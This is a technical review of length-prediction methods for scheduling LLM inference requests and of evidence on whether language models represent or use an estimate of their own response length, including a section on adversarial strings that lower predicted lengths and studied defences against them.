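Older servers ran requests in fixed batches, so a request that finished early had to wait for the longest one in its batch. Current servers mostly use continuous batching. After every token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones can take their places. New requests may still have to wait in the queue, however. By default, vLLM, the open-source serving software behind most of the experiments below, takes requests in order of arrival, so a few long responses can hold up many short ones.

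### Shortest first

Suppose a server handles one request at a time and generates 100 tokens a second. Three requests arrive almost together, and their responses will be 1,000, 50 and 50 tokens long, in order of arrival. The table shows when each one finishes, in seconds.

| Order | 1,000 tokens | First 50 | Second 50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Shortest first | 11.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
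| Shortest first, one short request predicted to be the longest | 10.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Shortest first, long request predicted to be the shortest | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |

Shortest-first scheduling delays the long request by one second and saves each short request ten seconds. If the predictor mistakes a short request for the longest, only that request finishes later. If the predictor mistakes the long request for the shortest, both short requests wait ten seconds longer, which eliminates the whole benefit. Mitzenmacher and Shahout conclude from this asymmetry that predictors should be most accurate on long jobs (*Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, 2025).

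The order of the predictions can matter more than their error. Predicting triple the true length for every request, as in the earlier example, would give an average error of 733 tokens here but still produce the best schedule. Predicting 50 tokens for all three requests would reduce the average error to 317 tokens but leave them in order of arrival. Swapping two requests of similar length adds little delay. For example, running a 60-token request before a 50-token one adds a tenth of a second to their combined completion times.

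Simulations in Mitzenmacher and Shahout's survey show how much even poor predictions can help. The simulated server handles one job at a time and is busy 80 percent of the time. The simulations draw each predicted duration at random from an exponential distribution whose mean is the true duration, so the average error is 74 percent of the true duration. The table gives the average time from arrival to completion as a multiple of the average job duration.

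| Scheduling rule | Exponential durations | Heavy-tailed durations |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 5.00 | 13.00 |
| Predicted "short" or "long" only, no interruptions | 3.76 | 6.72 |
| Predicted "short" or "long" only, with interruptions | 3.45 | 3.48 |
| Shortest predicted remaining time | 3.14 | 3.52 |
| Shortest true remaining time | 2.36 | 2.22 |

In simulations, sorting jobs into just short and long, with a well-chosen cut-off, gives most of the benefit of predicting each job's duration. Predictions help most when durations have a heavy tail, because a few very long jobs cause most of the waiting. But these simulations had no memory limit and no overhead for interruptions, whereas a language model server runs many requests together and each interruption adds overhead.

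### Interrupting a running request

Suppose the 1,000-token request has already run for two seconds when the two short ones arrive. Without interruptions, the short ones finish at 10.5 and 11 seconds. If the server pauses the long request, they finish at 2.5 and 3 seconds, and the long one finishes at 11 instead of 10. If the long request had only 30 tokens left, it would be better to finish it first. Shortest-remaining-time scheduling therefore compares how many tokens each request has left, so engineers want predictions that update as the model writes.

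A paused request still has a KV cache. The server can keep the cache and leave less room for other requests, move it to slower memory, or delete it and recompute it later. Shahout and colleagues' system, TRAIL, deletes it when memory runs out. Because the cache grows with every token, TRAIL allows interruptions only during the first

C × (initial length estimate)

tokens of a response. With C = 0.8 and an initial estimate of 200 tokens, the server can interrupt the request during its first 160 tokens but not after that. At 14 requests per second, C = 0.8 gave the lowest average latency, closely followed by 0.5. Both 0.2 and 1 did worse, so some interruptions help but too many cost more than they save.

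This rule protects underestimated requests from interruption, though they do the most harm. If the initial estimate is 50 tokens but the response runs to 500, the server can't interrupt it after token 40, even if the updated predictions have risen by then.

With Llama-3-8B on one GPU and Alpaca prompts, TRAIL's average latency was 1.66 to 2.01 times lower than that of vLLM serving requests in order of arrival, and its average time to first token was 1.76 to 24.07 times lower. TRAIL uses BERT's predictions from the prompt for the initial order and hidden states only for the updates. Hidden states account for only part of the improvement, because a version that used only BERT's predictions also beat vLLM, although by less.

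The predictor adds little computation. It has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion, so Shahout and colleagues estimate its overhead at 0.03 percent. This estimate excludes the computation needed to rebuild deleted caches, although the latency results include it. In large batches, each prediction takes about half a microsecond on the GPU or 6 to 9 microseconds on the CPU, which can run the predictor while the GPU computes the remaining layers.

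### EGTP and the padding ratio

Xie and colleagues combined EGTP, their entropy-weighted predictor, with a shortest-first scheduler on vLLM. The table compares EGTP with three other predictors on two workloads. Throughput is the number of requests completed per unit of time.

| Predictor | Long prompts: throughput | Completion time | Padding ratio | Reasoning: throughput | Completion time | Padding ratio |
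|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTP | 131.1 | 4.20 | 0.18 | 194.2 | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| TRAIL | 129.6 | 9.45 | 0.51 | 147.0 | 9.32 | 0.34 |
| OPT, length categories | 127.1 | 12.01 | 0.21 | 150.6 | 9.30 | 0.14 |
| BERT, direct estimate | 117.9 | 11.52 | 0.57 | 146.7 | 9.32 | 0.33 |

On long prompts, EGTP more than halved the average completion time compared with TRAIL, while throughput rose by only 1 percent. One would expect this from a better order, since reordering requests doesn't reduce the number of tokens to generate. On reasoning prompts, throughput rose by 29 percent over the next-best predictor, which a better order alone would not explain. Differences in the predictors' overhead or in how full the batches were might account for it. The comparison doesn't include runs that order requests by arrival or by true length, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain EGTP achieved.

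Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to less padding, and define the padding ratio as

(allocated resource − actual resource) / actual resource.

If four responses in a fixed batch have 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens and the server pads them all to 500, it allocates 2,000 positions for 800 tokens, a ratio of 1.5 padding positions per response token. This ratio is harder to interpret under continuous batching, because the 50-token response leaves the batch after 50 tokens and is never padded to 500.

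vLLM still leaves some memory unused because it allocates the KV cache in small blocks. With blocks of 16 tokens, the four responses would take up 848 positions, a ratio of 0.06. Predicting the lengths better would not reduce this waste, which comes from rounding up to whole blocks.

The definition doesn't specify which resource the ratio measures. It could be memory that the scheduler reserved from predicted lengths, or padding in a calculation that assumes fixed batches. Neither would be evidence that EGTP removed padding from a continuously batching server, and the completion times are more informative.

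### Sharing requests between machines

Wen and colleagues tested OUTLETS, their predictor built on a draft module, on a system with one machine for processing prompts and three for writing responses. The comparison system sent requests to the three machines in rotation and ran them in order of arrival. With OUTLETS, the system sent each request to the machine with the least predicted work left, and each machine first ran the requests with the shortest predicted responses.

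At 100 requests per second, enough to saturate the system, the 99th-percentile latency of requests under 800 tokens fell from 59.8 to 39.0 seconds (34.8 percent). Throughput rose from 17,800 to 18,400 tokens per second. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the latency reduction to running short requests first and some of the extra throughput to balancing the machines' loads. The 34.8 percent reduction applies only to short requests, which this policy speeds up by delaying long ones.

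Every run in the test had speculative decoding turned off to isolate the effect of scheduling, so the test doesn't show how much OUTLETS would help a server that also uses the draft module to generate text faster.

### Scheduling on the whole distribution

A single estimate can't distinguish a request that always takes 300 tokens from one that usually takes 100 but occasionally takes 1,900. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* introduces a score called Tail Inflated Expectation (TIE), which adds a penalty for the risk of a very long response:

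score = (mean length) + β × (mean length of the longest 10 percent of responses).

The server runs the requests with the lowest scores first. The weight β is between 0.1 and 0.5 and rises as the queue grows. Suppose request A always takes 300 tokens, while request B takes 100 tokens nine times in ten and 1,900 otherwise. B has the lower mean, 280 tokens, so ordering by the mean would run it first. But with β = 0.1, A scores 330 and B scores 470, so the server runs A first.

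Scheduling theory shows that ordering requests by mean predicted length gives the lowest average completion time when the predicted distributions are exactly right and one server runs one request at a time. Under those conditions, adding the penalty would be a slight mistake. The argument for adding it is that predicted distributions are often wrong, and an underestimated long request delays every request behind it.

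TIE's predictor is a fine-tuned DeBERTa model that reads the prompt's text, not hidden states. It was trained on 20 responses to each of 45,000 prompts, and the competing predictors were trained on the same total number of responses, one for each of 900,000 prompts. With Llama-3-8B at 100 requests per second, TIE reduced latency per token, including time in the queue, by a factor of 4.73 compared with serving requests in order of arrival, and by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best competitor, the ranking method of Fu and colleagues.

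The penalty accounts for only a small part of that advantage. TIE's average latency per token was 0.67 seconds with the full score and 0.75 with the predicted mean alone, compared with about 1.55 for the ranking method. Replacing the log-t distribution with a log-normal one raised TIE's latency to 1.63 seconds, so the assumed shape of the distribution mattered much more than the penalty. The test heavily overloaded the server, and even with TIE, users waited an average of 48 seconds for the first token, compared with 128 seconds when requests were served in order of arrival.

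The researchers also tested TIE on a batch of 10,000 prompts with no users waiting. It produced the first 3,000 responses in 98 seconds, compared with 140 for the ranking method and 229 for processing prompts in order of arrival. This helps someone who needs any 3,000 responses, but the measure favors methods that finish short responses first, and someone who needs all 10,000 would benefit less.

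Under any of these rules, a steady supply of short requests can keep a long one waiting indefinitely. TIE prevents this by multiplying a request's score by 0.9 for every 30 seconds in the queue. A starting score of 1,000 falls to about 349 after five minutes.

### Protecting against underestimates

MAPS, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a margin to each estimate so that no more than about a tenth of responses run longer than predicted. The scheduler uses the resulting upper bound to check whether a machine has enough memory:

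blocks needed = (prompt length + upper bound) / (tokens per block), rounded up.

A request with a 200-token prompt and an upper bound of 600 tokens on its response needs 50 blocks of 16 tokens. MAPS chooses the machine with the shortest queue among those with enough free blocks. Each machine runs the requests with the lowest bounds first.

Without the margin, average latency rose by 18.4 percent and 99th-percentile latency by 14.3 percent. At any moment, the margin is the same for every new request, so adding it doesn't change their order. Its benefit must therefore come mainly from the memory check, which helps the server avoid accepting requests it would later have to interrupt.

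Across two workloads and two models, MAPS reduced average latency by 42.6 percent and 99th-percentile latency by up to 84.8 percent compared with three existing serving systems. However, the set-up favoured MAPS, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the two machines that generated responses unequal memory, which puts systems that send requests to machines in rotation at a disadvantage. For Llama-3.1-8B, one machine could use 80 percent of its GPU memory and the other 50 percent.

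Better predictions would have helped little in this test. With the true lengths, 99th-percentile latency was at most about a fifth better than MAPS's, and average latency was slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using exact lengths restricts long requests to fewer machines, which can unbalance the load. A much smaller predictor, with an average error of 92 tokens on Alpaca instead of 56, still gave lower latency than all three existing systems.

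### Use in production

The published results for TRAIL, EGTP and OUTLETS come from experiments rather than live services. Wen and colleagues call their test system "production-grade", but the term refers to the software, not to a deployment. Zhang and colleagues report that vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, still send requests to machines in rotation.

Google has deployed a scheduler that predicts latency, not response length, in clusters of Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models. *Predicted-Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs*, by Mitra, Braun and colleagues, describes the scheduler, which is part of the open-source serving system llm-d. For each available server, it predicts how long a new request would wait for its first token and how long each later token would take.

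A small model based on decision trees takes as inputs the prompt's length, how much of the prompt the server has already cached, the number of running and waiting requests, memory use, and the number of prompt tokens the server is currently handling. It retrains continuously on recent traffic, and its average error is about 5 percent. Mitra and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the hardware, which takes about the same time to process the same request when the server is equally busy. Response length is harder to predict because the language model samples tokens at random.

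In production, the time to first token and the time between tokens fell by up to 40 percent. On a test workload modelled on a week of real traffic, the median request took 9.06 seconds, compared with 13.42 under the best hand-tuned rules and 15.98 when requests went directly to the servers. That is 32 percent less than under the best rules and 43 percent less than with direct connection, although Mitra and colleagues give 43 percent as the improvement over the best rules.

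Predicting latency helps to choose a server for a request, but it doesn't show which of two waiting requests will have the shorter response. Length predictors can estimate that, so an engineer could use both kinds of prediction.

### Requests that look short

A scheduler that favours requests with short predicted lengths gives users a reason to make theirs look short. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) showed that adding a short string to a request can lower the length predicted by a probe like TRAIL's. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the probe, which users of a commercial service wouldn't normally have. However, strings made for Llama-3-8B also reduced the predictions of Mistral-7B's probe by 59 percent on average, and strings made for Mistral reduced those of Llama's probe by 25 percent.

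The next table gives the average reductions in predicted and actual length.

| Model | Alpaca: predicted | Alpaca: actual | UltraChat: predicted | UltraChat: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 83% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79% | 12% | 33% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 34% | 7% | 3% |

The reductions in actual length may be underestimated, because many responses reached the 512-token cap, including 70 percent of Llama-3-8B's responses to the original Alpaca requests. The probes were also inaccurate even without an attack. Dai and colleagues had trained them on the lengths of Alpaca's reference answers instead of the models' own responses, and their predictions for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca were about 350 tokens too low.

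A probe trained on Llama's own response lengths is a better test. Its average error on new prompts was 49 tokens, compared with 174 for guessing the same length every time. Although accurate, this probe was just as easy to mislead. The added strings reduced its average prediction from 416 tokens to 48, while the average response shrank only from 426 to 346.

To measure the effect on a server, Dai and colleagues ran five workloads, each with 5 attacking requests and 20 ordinary ones. When the server could run 16 requests at once, the attacking requests finished 1.53 times as fast on average. The other users' average completion time hardly changed, but 43 percent of their requests finished later than without the attack. The 95th-percentile slowdown was a factor of 1.45.

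Much of the attackers' gain came from getting shorter responses rather than from moving up the queue. When the server had room for 64 requests, all 25 could run at once, yet the attacking requests still finished 1.33 times as fast. In a separate set of runs with 16 places, the speed-up was 1.43 when requests were scheduled by predicted length and 1.22 when they were served in order of arrival, where predictions have no effect. The speed-up was 1.10 when Dai and colleagues kept the original requests and changed only the predictions. Only nine requests were waiting for a place at the start, so the effect of moving up the queue could be larger on a busier server.

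The attack also made the responses worse. On Alpaca, Llama-3-8B's win rate against the dataset's reference answers fell from 84 to 23 percent. A user who wants a faster response would do better to ask for a concise answer, which reduced the average length from 455 tokens to between 315 and 345 and raised the win rate to 90.5 percent.

Updating the predictions during generation corrects some of the error caused by altering the requests. Among responses of at least 256 tokens, the gap between the predictions for the original and altered requests shrank from 95 tokens at the start to 20 at token 256. But under TRAIL's rule, a request with an initial estimate of 48 tokens can't be interrupted after token 38, so a large part of the correction would come too late.

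Dai and colleagues also tested two defences, again with 16 places. Raising every prediction below 120 tokens to 120 reduced the attackers' speed-up from 1.43 to 1.20, but the share of other users' requests that finished later rose from 37 to 59 percent. Rounding all predictions up to a multiple of 128 tokens reduced the speed-up from 1.42 to 1.25, close to the 1.22 that shorter responses gave when requests were served in order of arrival. It also reduced the other users' 95th-percentile slowdown from 1.43 to 1.13. However, the scheduler can then no longer distinguish a 20-token request from a 120-token one.

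## Does the model use an estimate of its own length?

A shopping list lets a reader guess how long a meal will take to cook, although it gives no times. A recipe may state the cooking time, but an experienced cook can ignore it and take the dish out when it looks done. Research on length prediction can likewise support three different claims about a language model:

- Length is **decodable** if a probe can predict it from the hidden states better than a fair baseline can.
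- Length is **represented** if some part of the hidden state tracks length itself across different kinds of task, and not just something that tends to go with length, such as the difficulty of the question.
- Length is **used** if later computation reads that part of the state, so that the model would stop at a different point if the value were different.

A probe may be able to decode response length from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't represent length, and a model may represent length without using it. Scheduling only requires that length be decodable, and the experiments described so far leave little doubt that it is. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model has settled on a response before writing it needs evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

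### Does stopping require a length estimate?

Xie and colleagues argue that if a model can determine when to produce EOS, its hidden states must implicitly encode signals about the eventual length of its response.

The earlier example of a model that stops with a probability of 1 percent at every step is a counterexample. Let E be the expected number of tokens still to come. The model always produces at least one more token, and with a probability of 0.99 that token isn't EOS and the situation repeats, so

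E = 1 + 0.99 × E, which gives E = 100.

The hidden states differ because the text differs, but the distribution of remaining lengths is the same after every one of them, whether the model has written one token or a thousand. So no probe can predict the remaining length better than a constant guess, even though the model ends each response without help.

Now suppose the chance of stopping at each token depends on the prompt, and is 2 percent for half the prompts and 0.5 percent for the rest, so responses average 50 and 200 tokens. A probe that identifies a prompt's group and guesses that group's median length has an average error of about 86 tokens, compared with 98 for the best constant guess. The ratio is 0.88, the same as for the prompt-end probe of Merzouk and colleagues on Mistral-7B's answers to GSM8K. The probe can predict length here even though the model doesn't track how many tokens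 remain. A response with a 0.5 percent chance of stopping at each token has 200 tokens to go on average, however many it already has.

Real models don't behave like this, since their chance of stopping changes a great deal over a response. But even a model that always stops in the right place may not need to predict the length. For example, a prompt might give a starting number and ask the model to halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, repeating until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, and starting from 27 takes 111. In both cases, the model only has to detect that it has just written 1 to stop correctly.

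Even if the prompt determines the length in this case, the prompt-end state may encode it only in the sense that the prompt's text does, which doesn't establish whether a probe can extract it. A model's ability to stop implies only that the final layer's state at each position determines the chance that the next token is EOS. At the end of the prompt, that chance is close to zero for almost any request, whether the response will have 50 tokens or 5,000.

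### The case for a representation

The experimental case that the model represents the length of its response is stronger than this general argument, though each step is open to objection. The argument is that a probe predicts length on prompts it was not fitted to, so it hasn't simply memorised its training data. The probe is linear, so it can't be working out the length by itself. It also works on kinds of text it never saw in training, and its estimate rises when the model writes "Wait". On this view, the simplest explanation is that the hidden states contain a length estimate.

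To check that the probe depends on a real link between states and lengths, Merzouk and colleagues trained two probes on shuffled lengths, using Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K. For one, they shuffled the remaining lengths within each response, as described earlier. For the other, they shuffled lengths across a whole training batch.

| Training labels | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median, no training | 70.2 |
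| Shuffled within each response | 67.6 |
| Shuffled across the batch | 66.5 |
| Correct | 34.5 |

The second shuffle does slightly better than the constant because a batch contains only eight responses, so many tokens receive a label from their own response. This gives the probe some information about whether that response is long.

This control is based on Hewitt and Liang's random-label test, but it measures something different. Hewitt and Liang scored their probes on the random labels themselves, so a high score showed that a probe could memorise. Merzouk and colleagues scored theirs on the correct labels of new responses, so a probe could memorise every shuffled label in its training set and still do badly. The evidence against memorisation is the low error on new prompts. The shuffled-label probes show that nothing else in the training procedure produces low errors by accident.

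Neither check shows what the probe detects. In a word problem with four quantities to calculate, the hidden states might record which quantities the model still has to calculate. The probe would predict the remaining length well from that record, and it would need correct labels to learn to do so, even though the hidden states contained no estimate of length.

Merzouk and colleagues also argue that a single linear layer can't compute its target from weak features. The layer can't combine features in complicated ways, but it can add them up, and it has 135,168 inputs to add. Their regression on prompt length and word counts is also a weighted sum of weak features, and it achieves half of the prompt-end probe's improvement over the constant.

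### Transfer across seven datasets

A probe that detects length itself should still work when the kind of text changes. The next table breaks down the results of the transfer test by Merzouk and colleagues, in which a probe succeeds on a new dataset if it predicts length more accurately than always guessing that dataset's median. The test used five datasets each for Llama and Mistral and all seven for Olmo.

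| Trained on | Tested on | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Other ordinary questions | 19 of 26 |
| Ordinary questions | Counting tasks | 10 of 18 |
| Counting tasks | Ordinary questions | 0 of 22 |
| One counting task | The other counting task | 2 of 6 |

In total, as reported earlier, probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, and those trained on counting succeeded in 2 of 28. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that training on varied questions leads a probe to learn a more general direction, which also works for the counting tasks.

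Position could also explain the successes on counting. For Llama and Olmo, the counting responses have lengths spread roughly evenly from 2 to 602 tokens. Among the responses that are still running after t tokens, the remaining length is equally likely to be anything up to 602 − t. The best guess from position alone is half of that,

(602 − t) / 2,

and its average error is about 100 tokens, compared with about 118 for the constant. These two models account for nine of the ten successes, and the lowest error among the nine is 100.4 tokens. A probe that had learned only to lower its estimate as a response goes on could have done as well. The tenth success, for Mistral, was only 8 percent better than the constant.

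Position may also help with prediction across ordinary datasets, but Merzouk and colleagues don't report how well it would predict length there. GSM8K was the hardest dataset to transfer to, with two successes in six attempts, compared with 27 in 38 for the other datasets. Its responses are short, so a probe trained on longer ones can easily overestimate their length.

The counts are also weaker evidence than they appear. By a standard significance test, a gap at least as large as the one between 29 of 44 and 2 of 28 would arise by chance about 4 times in 10 million. But the test assumes that all 72 cases are independent. They come from only 15 combinations of model and training set, and a probe that guesses too high on one dataset will often do so on another. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and also report the ordinary-question probes' successes by model: 7 of 12 for Llama,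 4 of 8 for Mistral and 18 of 24 for Olmo. The difference remains if one counts probes instead of cases. All nine probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded on at least one other dataset, while four of the six trained on counting succeeded on none.

The jump at "Wait" is weak evidence because, as described earlier, a fixed weight for the word itself would produce it. Overall, the probes probably detect something that many tasks share, which could be length or a mixture of position, difficulty and unfinished work. To distinguish these, a researcher could vary the length while keeping the question the same, for example by adding "give only the final number" to half of the GSM8K problems. A probe that had never seen such instructions and detected only difficulty would predict the same length for both halves.

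### First-token shortcuts

Dong and colleagues recognised a related problem at the end of the prompt, which they call a first-token shortcut. A probe may predict a later attribute just by detecting what the response's first token will be, as in their example of yes-or-no answers in two languages.

They worded the prompts to avoid this. In the multiple-choice tasks, for example, they told the model to write an analysis first and its answer last, so that the first word wouldn't reveal whether the answer would be A or D.

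The length experiments did not use this remedy. The tuned models received the UltraChat questions unmodified and could open their responses in any way. A response that starts with a heading will usually be longer than one that starts with "Yes" or a number, so the high correlations for length may come partly from such cues. A simple baseline could measure how much by predicting, for each response, the average length of training responses that start with the same token.

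Their test on maths problems comes closer to ruling out the shortcut. They prompted tuned models to begin with "Step 1:", so the first token should have been the same for every problem. The probe's predictions of the number of steps still correlated strongly with the actual number for these models. A good prediction of this coarse measure of length evidently doesn't depend on the first token.

But even when the first token is fixed, a probe can still use information from the prompt. A problem with six quantities needs more steps than one with two, and a probe can detect this from the hidden state even if the model has no plan for its response. Likewise, in the Count task, the first token is always 0 but the prompt states the final number. Fixing the first token works best for attributes that the prompt leaves open, such as which animal will appear in a story. Length is seldom that open, because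 the request usually suggests how much to write.

### Steering

If a direction in the hidden states matters to the model, pushing the states along it should change the model's behaviour. This is called steering. Merzouk and colleagues took the part of their remaining-length probe that applies to one layer, written w, and added a multiple of it to that layer's state at every position while Llama-3.1-8B answered GSM8K problems:

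new h = h + α × w / (length of w).

At layer 24, responses became steadily longer as α rose. At α = −8, the typical response was 0.65 times as long as without steering, and at α = 8 it was 1.21 times as long. The text remained fairly probable under the unsteered model in this range. But Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer and the range after seeing the results, and length changed less regularly with α at the other two layers they tried. At α = 4, responses got shorter at layer 8, while two-thirds of those at layer 16 reached the 1,024-token cap. They did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

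They also did not steer along a random direction for comparison, and doing so can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of one type of story event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The direction found by a probe had much larger effects, so the result held up, but that would not have been clear without the comparison. For length, the symmetry at layer 24 is some evidence that the direction matters, since a generally disruptive push would be unlikely to shorten responses when applied one way and lengthen them when reversed.

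Even with a random control, steering would show only that the direction *can* affect length. It may push the states to values they never have in normal use. Steering could also work without any length estimate. Layers add to a running sum, so part of what is added at layer 24 reaches the final layer and can directly raise or lower the score of EOS. A remaining-length probe is likely to pick up such a direction, because EOS tends to have a high score just when few tokens remain. In the constant-chance example, raising the chance of stopping from 1 to 1.5 percent shortens the average response from 100 tokens to 67, even though the model has no length estimate.

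An experiment by Sheng and colleagues fits this explanation. They steered reasoning models along the direction in which the average hidden state moves as maths problems get harder. Steering backwards shortened the reasoning but not the final answer, and usually lowered accuracy. It also raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, far more than the scores of EOS or randomly chosen tokens. They conclude that the models plan the amount of reasoning in advance and control it through this direction. But the direction comes from differences in difficulty, so steering along it may make the rest of the network process an easy problem as a hard one, and therefore reason for longer.

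### Removing or replacing the natural signal

To find out whether ordinary generation reads a direction, a researcher has to interfere with the values that the model itself produces. One way is ablation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models settle on a language to write in, uses the formula

new h = h − ((h − μ) · d) × d,

where d is the direction, scaled to a length of one, and μ is the average state. The dot product measures how far the state lies from the average along d. Subtracting that amount leaves every state with the same, average value along d and changes nothing else. For comparison, the experiment also pushes states along random directions by the same distance as in its steering runs.

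Ablating the length direction would leave the model able to generate text but remove the direction's information about the particular response. If the model uses this information, its responses should fit their prompts less well. One-line answers might run on, and long explanations might stop early. Ablating random directions should have no such effect.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model may encode the same information in several directions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) allows for this by removing between 2 and 64 dimensions at a time, and compares each removal with the removal of a random set of the same size.

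The other method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes to match. Ma and Rui (2026) used it on rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model might end the second line with "night". In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could predict the rhyme from the state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did at any layer. Replacing the state at the first line's last word, such as "fright", did change the rhyme in those two models, so they apparently get the rhyme from that word and don't use the information at the line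 break.

The same could easily happen with length. A probe may be able to read "short answer wanted" from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, while the model instead attends to the words "in one sentence" at each step as it writes.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used patching to examine Dong and colleagues' finding that the prompt-end state predicts which animal will appear in the next sentence of a story. They first reproduced the finding in Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in all but the first layer. Then they replaced the prompt-end state in every layer with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they patched, fewer than 10 percent of the outputs switched to that animal, and most kept the original one. These models therefore don't get the animal mainly from the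 position that the probe reads, although patching worked somewhat better in Llama-3-8B than in the others.

Nobody has reported this experiment for the length of ordinary responses. It would pair prompts that usually get short responses with prompts that usually get long ones, and compare response lengths over many samples. The two prompts in each pair would need to have the same likely first response token, because patching the whole state also transfers that token. A model that has written "Yes" may stop early for that reason alone.

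### Where a model does count down

For some tasks, patching has shown that a model uses a target length. Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for sentences such as "a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". They compared two prompts that differed only in the number of words requested, and stopped the longer sentence where the shorter one would end. Then they replaced the hidden state at the token "-word", which follows the number, with the corresponding state from the prompt with the shorter target. If the model gets its target from that state, it should now predict "telescope" as the next word.

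From about layer 4 to layer 18, the copied state sharply raised the score of the final word, but after layer 18 it had almost no effect. Information about the target has evidently reached later positions by layer 18, which also contains the three attention heads that compare position with target. Dunefsky and colleagues chose these heads by the size of their output, so the evidence for the heads is less direct than for the copied state.

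The model can also get the target length from examples in the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and the model had to continue a third. Copying in states from the closing marks of 10- to 24-character strings made the model predict that the third string would end at about the shorter length. To find other uses of the heads, Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found tweets quoted in news articles, haikus, table cells and 64-character hashes.

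A rule, a format or an earlier example fixes the length of all of these fairly exactly. The remaining length of an explanation of photosynthesis depends instead on what is left to explain, so the result doesn't show that the model uses a length estimate when it answers an ordinary question. The result also concerns counts of words and characters within part of a response, while the length probes predict how many tokens remain in the whole response.

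### The word "planning"

Dong and colleagues define planning in terms of successful probing, and by that definition models do plan the length of their responses. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the encoded attributes influence what the model writes, and list causal experiments as future work. But they also write that models "plan ahead", which most readers will take to mean that the plan guides the response.

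Merzouk and colleagues have similar evidence, plus a steering experiment, but they deliberately avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses the estimate. They are less cautious about representation. They write in their abstract that models have "a linearly decodable internal representation of output length", although their controls don't rule out quantities that merely correlate with length.

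Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if an internal representation of a goal causes it both to reach that goal and to write a lead-up that suits it. A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" meets both conditions. They don't accept a probe's ability to predict future tokens as evidence of planning, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires causal evidence, and finds that the small model Gemma-2-2B completes a rhyming task by improvising.

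A model that planned its length in this stricter sense would stop near a certain point because of an internal target, and would also shape the text to fit, perhaps by giving two examples instead of five. The sentence-writing experiment with Llama-3.1-70B supports the idea that a target affects where the model stops. It can't show that the target shaped the earlier text, because Dunefsky and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts for which the model wrote the same words up to the point where the shorter sentence ended.
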